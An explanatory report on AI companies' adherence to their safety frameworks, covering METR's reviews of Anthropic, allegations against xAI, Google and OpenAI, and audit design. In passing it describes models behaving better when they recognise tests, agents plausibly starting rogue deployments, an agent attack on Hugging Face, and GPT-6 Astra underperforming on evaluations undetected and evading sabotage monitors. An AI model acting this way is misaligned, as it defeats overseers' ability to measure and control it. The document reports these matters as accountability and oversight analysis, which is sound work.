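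METR agreed with the conclusion but had two major objections to the argument. One concerned the alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations meant to show whether the model had harmful goals. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or how much difference it made. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. None of it was severe, but the assessment might also miss something worse. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment. METR recorded its view of this claim as "uncertain", the lowest grade it gave any claim in the review.

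The other objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not trust to detect worrying new abilities.

METR sent Anthropic a draft of the review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March. The revision led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. One significant issue was that the original report treated reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for success at tasks, as the main way dangerous goals could arise, although earlier stages of training might also produce them. The other was that the report did not clearly define, in testable terms, the abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommends the review of the original, because it covers the report as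 Anthropic first submitted it.

METR dropped some objections because of information that Anthropic shared privately and did not add to the report, so readers cannot examine it. In one case, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

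METR also acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic published its first regular risk report later that February, under a rewritten policy that also dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause. METR reviewed only the section on automated research and development. There, Anthropic claimed a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. The worry is that AI able to do the work of whole research teams could suddenly speed up the development of weapons or of AI itself.

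Anthropic's argument had three steps. First, Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so it could not automate AI research. Second, AI research was a good early indicator for other fields, so the model could not automate those either. Third, the risk was therefore very low. Since most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, the first step rested mainly on the same survey of 16 employees.

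For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the survey's questions, an account of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of its research. METR had no specific redactions to assess. Much of the evidence was unpublished rather than redacted, and METR did not consider whether Anthropic should have released more of it.

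The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have picked the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous "unlikely" could not have shown that the chance was very low.

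The participants also disagreed at first. Three answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR pointed out that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, and that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

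The wording may also have influenced the answers. Participants read in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and in the crucial table they answered questions about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR was sceptical of such surveys anyway, because its own randomised trials had shown that people can badly misjudge the effect of AI on their work.

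METR also found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one of the five as a "no". That person had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one had not said. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it published an updated review without this criticism next to the original.

The other steps of the argument were also weak. AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher, for instance if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR thought AI research would probably be automated before other dangerous fields, but Anthropic had not argued for this.

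METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It still accepted that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating research in a dangerous field.

Those months of public use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but they are weak evidence about the next model. A company also can't use this kind of evidence to decide whether to release a model, because it only exists after release. METR's review came out in May, and its conclusion does not cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) had assessed a month earlier.

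### What Anthropic's policy requires now

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both 2026 reviews but did not, even when METR found its argument inadequate, and this counts in the company's favour. It had also let METR announce that the reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive information but not block a review.

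Anthropic describes an external review process in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. Reviewers may publish anything that is not confidential, including complaints about how the company treated them. They receive the risk report with only the redactions that the law or the company's legal rights require. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose its directors, must approve the choice of reviewer.

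However, the policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automated research is plausibly a substantial reason. Anthropic decides whether a model meets this definition, so the requirement depends on the company's own assessment of automated research, the subject on which METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

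Reviewers also receive the report late, up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and have 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy will normally have approved it. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

Since 29 April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of any risk report, whether or not the two conditions hold. It did not request one for the report Anthropic published on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports the same in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), his section-by-section review of the document, and adds that the Trust should at least request a review next time. The automatic requirement apparently did not apply, because Anthropic held that AI had made its research significantly faster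 but not yet twice as fast.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Senior staff had argued both for and against the change, so an outside opinion would have been useful. The company also removed one incident from the public version of its assessment.

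Anthropic gave its own model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. After 24 minutes the model produced a critique that described the draft as largely faithful, but argued that one section was too reassuring and that Anthropic could have published the missing incident in a more abstract form. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. Publishing them was creditable, but the review was far from independent, because the company's own product was reviewing the company's claims about its products.

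The public has learned much from the risk reports, though GovAI notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic has committed to an independent METR review of three security incidents involving its models, and Congressman Casar's office (2026) has asked to see the full findings.

### One assessor, four companies

In the three reviews, Anthropic wrote an argument and METR criticised it. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote the assessment itself, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly research was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what it could disclose,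 and then wrote a public report on all four.

The report assesses the companies over a month, so it can include models that a company keeps for internal use. Most outside assessments cover one model at its release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that regular company-wide assessments are much more promising for misalignment risks, and that the wider access let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

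METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which gave METR more independence than it had in the earlier reviews. As a courtesy, METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. However, METR warns that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

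Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company started the process, disliked what METR found and withdrew. If companies with bad results are the most likely to leave, the published findings will tend to make the industry look better than it is.

Companies could also remove or anonymise details about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR explains that its work depends on good relations with them. That is understandable, but the report therefore doesn't show which of the four supervises its agents best. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late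 2026.

### What METR could check

METR was good at testing reasoning. It saw from the survey's answer options that the survey could not support a claim of "very low" risk, however the 16 employees answered. It also checked whether Anthropic had reported its evidence fairly, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Both findings required access to documents that the public has not seen, but not to a model.

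It was much harder to establish whether the facts Anthropic supplied were true. The table gives some examples from METR's own accounts.

| What Anthropic told METR | How METR followed it up | What METR still had to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the 2025 questionnaire | Arranged to interview employees who had not seen the answers | It had interviewed only one by publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies |
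| An estimate of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown | Asked how Anthropic had calculated it | The figures, which it could not directly verify |
| No employee had reported a breach of the policy related to sabotage | Asked Anthropic directly | Anthropic's statement |
| A scan of training tasks for harmful incentives had failed on 4% of them, but a basic human check found those no more worrying than the rest | Took both the failure and the check into account | Anthropic's account of the check |
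| Five survey participants had clarified their answers | Read the questions and asked about the follow-up | Summaries of the exchanges |

The interviews were a sensible idea because a company that wanted to mislead a reviewer would have to get its employees to give the same false answers. METR could contact staff privately instead of relying only on volunteers. It also asked Anthropic to let employees read the completed questionnaire, so that anyone who spotted a false answer could object. But one interview is very little evidence about a company of that size.

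A METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents. In this case, METR could judge the software from its own results rather than rely on the company's answers, and it used those results in the Frontier Risk Report.

Reviewers can also miss a problem because the company has not noticed it. For eleven months from May 2025, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it retrospectively raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" because the February report had not covered these platforms.

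METR had not reviewed the parts of that report about chemical and biological weapons. Those parts did not mention the platforms, so METR probably would have had no reason to ask about them even if it had. To find the gap, a reviewer would have needed a complete list of the ways people could reach Anthropic's models and permission to test the filters on each one.

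## Have developers kept to their published frameworks?

METR saw material that Anthropic had not published, but most outsiders have only a company's framework, its system cards and statements from its press office. They can sometimes find an apparent breach by comparing a rule in one document with an account of what the company did in another.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks companies' safety policies on a dashboard called Watchtower, has made most of the public allegations. It campaigns for stricter rules, so it has a reason to read unclear clauses against the companies, just as the companies have an equally obvious reason to read them in their own favour. Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, how a clause is read can also determine whether a company broke the law.

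### xAI's limit on lying

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's account of the simplest case. xAI's first framework, published in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version came out that August, six months after the deadline xAI had accepted in Seoul, and contained an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that benchmark.

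xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts as an agent. xAI may have had a point about the test, since a benchmark of false statements could be a poor guide to a tool that mostly writes code. But that is a reason to write an exemption into the rule, and xAI had finished writing the rule a week earlier.

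This looks like a clear departure from the framework. xAI's best defence may be that the framework's wording is noncommittal, as METR noticed, and describes thresholds that the company "may utilize". The release also came before SB 53 took effect, so xAI faced no penalty under that law.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but evidently means dishonesty.) That model complied with the rule. It also lied in almost half of the test, so its compliance is not very reassuring.

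### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of Deep Think. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, and that people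 had therefore used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

The inference is reasonable but unproven, and it may matter less than the group suggests. The clause depends on how much performance improved, regardless of the underlying model. If Google got from 31% to 85% by letting an old model reason for longer, the increase is still plausibly material, so Google's first answer didn't address the relevant question.

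The second answer is better because the quoted clause requires Google to run evaluations but does not mention publishing them. If the additional tests covered the severe risks in the framework, Google kept this promise, even though it did not publish the results. Which model it was matters more under SB 53, which requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model.

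### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its own framework required, and had therefore broken SB 53.

The disputed rule is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes the risk at each threshold in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. At High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protections "for large-scale internal deployment" against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. The worry is that a model good at hacking could get around OpenAI's own controls. The safeguards column has no condition about how long the model can work alone.

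The risk column does mention autonomy. OpenAI wrote there that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to take a series of actions long enough to carry out a threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability and long-range autonomy occur together, and it promised to clarify this in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan (*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026) that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the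 Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The company said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

The rest of the framework partly supports each side. A separate table lists long-range autonomy as a subject for research, and OpenAI's potential response there is a report on misalignment safeguards for models rated High. This suggests that OpenAI had the combination in mind. Read literally, though, the entry would require a report for any model rated High in any category.

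A third passage is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. The framework lists claims that the company could use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, and the first is that the model cannot act autonomously. A lack of autonomy would then be one way to satisfy the requirement rather than an exemption from writing a safeguards report. OpenAI should have made that argument in such a report, for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. The critics' reading fits the text better, although OpenAI may well be telling the truth about what it intended.

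OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had been monitoring internal use of Codex only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. It also wrote that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench. So even on OpenAI's reading, the exemption depended on an ability that the company could not measure well.

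The same document also contains some contrary evidence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model before release and found that it was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. That is a long time to stay on task, though it is not the same as completing an attack unaided. The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

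As a precaution, OpenAI also treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but it did not apply the same reasoning to autonomy.

California's attorney general could have tested the allegation. His office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Was OpenAI supposed to stop?

The argument returned in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. His question is fair, because OpenAI can no longer easily answer it with its narrower reading. The attack involved hundreds of agents, though OpenAI might reply that a cybersecurity test is not a "large-scale internal deployment".

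OpenAI has since applied the rule to a later model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the framework requires safeguards even for internal use, given Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously. This is consistent with the interpretation OpenAI gave in February.

Johnston and others also argued that the models behind the attack had reached "Critical", the highest cyber threshold. At that level the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would be good enough. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and build working exploits "of all severity levels" for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

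Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models had crossed the threshold, but conceded that the phrase about severity leaves room for dispute because the exploits used may not have been of the most serious kind. The second way to cross the threshold doesn't depend on severity, but it is open to dispute over whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the strategy was new. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said it would publish a technical report.

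On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Four weeks later, it released Astra and confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold.

It is not clear whether OpenAI halted development in between. The system card describes encrypted copies of the model, monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task, and alignment tests that a model has to pass before internal use. OpenAI paused non-compliant work until it complied, which is narrower than halting development. However, the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified its standards, so a halt could last only a few days. OpenAI also stated in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

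### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project made another allegation, this time under the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May for SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group counted at least three violations of the law during the year. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and had not published a risk tier for any of them.

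In its framework, OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", but it attaches no particular safeguards to the tiers and has defined no tiers for harmful manipulation. Forlini describes a stricter commitment, in which OpenAI assigns each new model a tier in each of four categories, with different safeguards for each tier.

Other passages are firmer. OpenAI commits to reviewing the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and to running tests before deployment that indicate whether a model has reached a new tier. It records the results in a model report and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere. The framework does not expressly promise that these details will include the tier, though it is an obvious one to include.

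The omission makes little practical difference for cyberattacks. OpenAI publicly rated Astra as Critical under its other framework and reused that threshold's wording almost exactly for Tier 3, so anyone with both documents can work out the tier.

Loss of control is different because the Preparedness Framework has no matching category. OpenAI did report that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform in evaluations without detection and could sometimes get past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. In the governance framework, a Tier 2 model can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". OpenAI did not publish a tier, so readers cannot tell whether it thought that evading detection sometimes, on some tasks, met this definition.

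OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, while the governance framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. This response does not explain the missing tiers. OpenAI had updated the Astra system card six times by 29 September, but the tiers do not appear in its log of those changes.

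If the allegation is only that OpenAI failed to publish a number, it is weaker than the one about Codex. It would be much stronger if OpenAI never assessed loss of control against its tiers, but the public documents do not show whether it made that assessment.

### Anthropic's changed policy

Anthropic's best-known retreat was a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had, in effect, committed the company to pause if a model reached a certain capability before matching safeguards were in place. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. People can object to this change without showing that Anthropic breached the policy, and showing that it followed its amendment procedure would not answer their objection.

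Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the rewriting at Anthropic. He gave his personal reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The first is that he saw no plausible way for Anthropic to meet the next set of requirements in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the business so much that the effect would be similar. People generally understood the old policy to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed hackers once its models crossed the next thresholds, which the company's leaders thought could well happen within two years.

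He also thinks that a pause by one company would achieve little, because some competitors would treat it as an opportunity and it would not necessarily alarm governments. The company might be in what he calls the "grey zone", where it can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic has been in that zone since May 2025, when it added protections against help with chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work on such evidence might only seem to be raising a false alarm.

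One of his reasons concerns honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments as a result.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) without something like the old policy, because many departments had to cooperate and a public goal made them do so. He concludes that such goals work when they are ambitious but achievable. Version 3 therefore contains a roadmap of goals that Anthropic thinks it can meet, regular risk reports, and a separate list of measures the whole industry should take, which Anthropic no longer implies it will take alone.

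In response to the accusation that Anthropic broke a promise, he says the company always reserved the right to revise the policy, including where other developers had not made similar commitments. He accepts that the policy led many people to believe Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

Gallagher considers this the most important of the Midas Project's cases, because the law does not prevent it. She cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient. She also points out that Anthropic's separate compliance framework attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. Anthropic could therefore drop its strongest promise without changing the document that the law enforces.

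The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Gallagher writes that the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. Karnofsky accepts that society can't leave this up to the companies, and sees some value in regulators hearing it. They disagree about whether a written promise is worth having if the company will probably break it. Karnofsky thinks such a promise distorts the company's judgement every day until it fails. He considered keeping the old policy until a model forced a decision, but feared this would teach other developers to drop their commitments once they became inconvenient enough. A critic could answer that other developers have learned to do this anyway.

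His point about pressure is persuasive, but it also supports the critics' case. If a consequence makes a company reluctant to report a danger, one remedy is to remove the consequence and another is to have someone else do the reporting. Removing the consequence may have made Anthropic more candid, though a candid report reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August, but one small increase is weak evidence of greater candor.

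Anthropic had earlier agreed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. Dropping the pause from its own policy is hard to reconcile with that commitment. Anthropic could reply that this situation has not yet arisen, and Karnofsky does not believe the company has released a high-risk system so far. If it ever did, the policy change might lead to a breach of the Seoul commitments, even though the change was proper under the policy.

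### Scorecards

Individual disputes give little idea of how common lapses are, since the Midas Project presumably publicises the ones it finds most striking. Scorecards instead apply the same criteria to every company. The Midas Project (2025) checked the sixteen original signatories for its Seoul tracker when the deadline for publishing frameworks arrived, and found that most, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not met every part of the promise.

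"Every component" is a demanding standard because a company that published a decent framework with one element missing fails it, just as a company that published nothing does. Meta's framework was good enough for OpenAI to acknowledge it two months later as an influence on its own framework.

In a 2025 study, Wang and others examined how companies had followed up on the 2023 White House commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, also grades companies in its AI Safety Index. Both assessments depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a low score may mean that a company did not do something or only that it did not publish the evidence. The difference matters most for security, because a company that protects its model weights extremely well has good reasons not to describe how, and might get the same score as a company with no protection.

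A company can also earn a higher score than it deserves by describing its practices at length, because scorers usually can't check whether the description is true. Scorecards are most reliable for promises to publish something. For example, anyone could read the draft framework that xAI published in February 2025 and see that it consisted largely of placeholders.

### What an audit could settle

An auditor with access to internal records could resolve some of these disputes in an afternoon and others not at all.

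| Case | Kind of dispute | What records could settle | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | Departure from the text | Whether anyone decided before release that the limit did not cover coding models | Whether 50% is a sensible limit |
| Google, Deep Think | Alleged departure | Which model it ran on; what Google tested, and when | How large an increase is "material" |
| OpenAI, halt at Critical | Alleged departure, partly over meaning | When OpenAI wrote its Critical standards, and whether training continued before then | Whether the models in the July attack had already reached Critical |
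| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Meaning | How staff understood the rule before February 2026 | Whether the text or the intention should prevail |
| OpenAI, missing tiers | Meaning | Whether unpublished reports contain tiers | Whether "details" includes them |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Change of rule | Whether Anthropic followed its procedure for changes | Whether the new policy is good enough |

Old emails would be especially useful in the Codex case. If they showed that OpenAI's staff had planned on the narrower reading for months, the company's explanation would be much more believable. The explanation would look like an excuse if staff had been preparing a safeguards report and ran out of time. Even if the emails supported OpenAI, a court might hold the company to what it published. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model ships. An auditor could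 at least make a company write down its reading of an unclear clause before release, when it does not yet know which reading it will need.

Gallagher also warns that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with its compliance framework, because she thinks Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. But an auditor could still look for signs of the pressure Karnofsky describes by comparing successive drafts of Anthropic's capability assessments from before February 2026 to see whether the conclusions became more reassuring as a threshold came closer.

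## What would a full compliance audit consist of?

An auditor can compare drafts of a capability assessment only if the company has agreed to share them. Before the work starts, the auditor and the company also have to agree on what would count as a breach, who will read the findings and whether a bad result will delay anything. Homewood and colleagues found no practical guidance on such reviews when they wrote in 2025. They divide the design of a review into six decisions and describe three levels of ambition for each.

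### Six decisions

| Decision | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| What they see | Structural documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Structural and procedural documents, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical sources |
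| How they judge compliance | Grade the framework as written | Check a short list of controls | Check a detailed list of controls |
| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected customers, industry bodies and governments | A summary, with detailed results for the same selected groups |
| What a bad result delays | Nothing | Certain actions, until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions, until the company complies in a wider set of key areas |
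| When | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) appear in all three columns because they have long experience with compliance reviews and with clients that hold confidential information, such as banks and defence companies, but Homewood and colleagues rate the four firms' AI expertise as low. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research understand frontier models well, but had no experience with compliance reviews when the paper came out. An AI developer can hire one firm of each kind, although it may then be unclear which is to blame if the review misses something.

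The four kinds of information differ in how close they are to the work itself. Structural sources show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports, request tickets and approval emails, show how it carries out those intentions. Reviewers get operational information by interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings or following one task from start to finish. Technical sources include system logs, test results and findings from the reviewers' own tests of live systems. A reviewer who saw only structural sources could confirm that a company has an officer in charge of its framework, but probably couldn't tell whether that officer has any influence.

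The reviewer could grade each commitment in the framework directly. This takes little work, and readers can easily match the grades to the text, but two reviewers might grade a vague commitment quite differently. The alternative is to translate the commitments into controls, which are specific policies, procedures or technical measures. In one example, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after the model's release, and the five controls include assigning two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls for each objective and notes any deviations.

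Homewood and colleagues would let the company, or a firm it hires, write the controls. A lenient translation could undo a strict commitment. If staff held every meeting on time but never corrected the safety case, the reviewer would have to mark that control "yes" even though the safety case had become wrong. (The paper also considers grading each process on a five-step scale of maturity, but thinks this probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.)

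Even in the comprehensive option, a bad result delays a release or a training run only if the problem is in an area the company chose beforehand. The company may also decide which findings it agrees with. Homewood and colleagues discuss a stricter rule requiring the company to comply in every area before going ahead, but do not suggest it at any of the three levels. They warn that it could be costly and turn staff against the reviews.

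Yearly reviews are predictable, so staff may follow the rules more carefully when one is due and relax afterwards. If a company releases several models a year, a yearly reviewer will also mostly examine decisions the company has already acted on. If each release triggered a review, staff would be most careful when it mattered most, but the review could delay the release.

Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either of the first two options in their first review. Under the minimalist option, an accounting firm would read a company's organisation charts at a time that suited the company, and the company would then announce that a review had taken place. The board might learn something, but the public would have almost no more evidence of adherence than before. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 go well beyond this.

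### What financial and security auditors already do

Financial auditors judge a company's accounts against rules set before the audit begins. Brundage and colleagues want the same for frontier AI, and suggest that auditors record their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, as scientists do when they pre-register a study. This makes it harder for the auditor or the company to adjust the standard to fit the outcome. But nobody has yet agreed on sufficiently detailed criteria.

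Security auditors distinguish between how a control is designed and how it operates. A well-designed lock is useless if staff prop the door open. SOC 2 reports, which cover how a service company protects its customers' data, make this distinction. According to Roval, which sells software for governing AI agents, a Type I report covers the design of the controls at one point in time, while a Type II report covers how well they worked over six to twelve months. A framework and internal procedures are evidence only of design, so a compliance audit that examined only these documents would resemble a Type I report.

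Financial auditors also have more verdicts than pass and fail. They give an unqualified opinion if the accounts are sound, a qualified one if they are sound except for a specified problem, and an adverse one if the problems are so widespread that nobody should rely on the accounts. If they cannot get enough evidence, they disclaim an opinion. Separately, they tell readers how thorough the work was, giving "reasonable" assurance after a full audit and "limited" assurance after a lighter review. They usually express limited assurance by reporting that they found no sign of a problem.

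### An example: two approvals for every access

Suppose a framework requires two people to approve every access to model weights. An auditor would still need to know whether it counts as access when an automated service loads the weights to answer customers' requests, whether the person who wants access can be one of the two approvers, and whether the second approval can come afterwards in an emergency.

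The auditor and the company might agree in writing that the rule covers every occasion on which a person, or a program that a person has started, reads or copies the weights. Both approvers must be people other than the requester, and both must approve beforehand. The framework mentions no emergencies, so there is no exception for them. The auditor then asks for:

- the written procedure and the list of people who may approve requests
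- the settings of the system that controls access, including who can override it
- the full log of accesses over the past year, taken directly from the storage system
- the approval records, with names and times
- reports of any violations that the company found itself.

To check the design, the auditor asks an employee to try opening a dummy file with only one approval, and then with their own approval as the second. If the system allows either attempt, the control has a design fault, even if nobody has exploited it.

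To check the operation, the auditor draws a random sample from the access log and looks for two valid approvals for each access. A sample drawn from the approval records would miss the worst violations, because an access that nobody approved has no approval record. Homewood and colleagues list approval emails as procedural sources and system logs as technical ones, so a company that chose their middle option might hand over the emails without the log.

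The size of the sample depends on what the auditor wants to be able to detect. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all accesses broke the rule. If the log is large and the auditor picks *n* accesses at random, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 5% of accesses broke the rule, an auditor would need to sample at least 59 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one violation, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ is just over 0.95.

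A clean sample of 59 is therefore good evidence that fewer than one in twenty accesses broke the rule, but poor evidence that none did. If 1% of a company's 20,000 accesses in a year broke the rule, the auditor would miss all 200 violations about 55% of the time. A 95% chance of finding at least one violation requires a sample of 299 if the violation rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is one in a thousand. A thief may need only one improper access, and a sample of 59 would have about a 0.3% chance of including a single violation among the 20,000.

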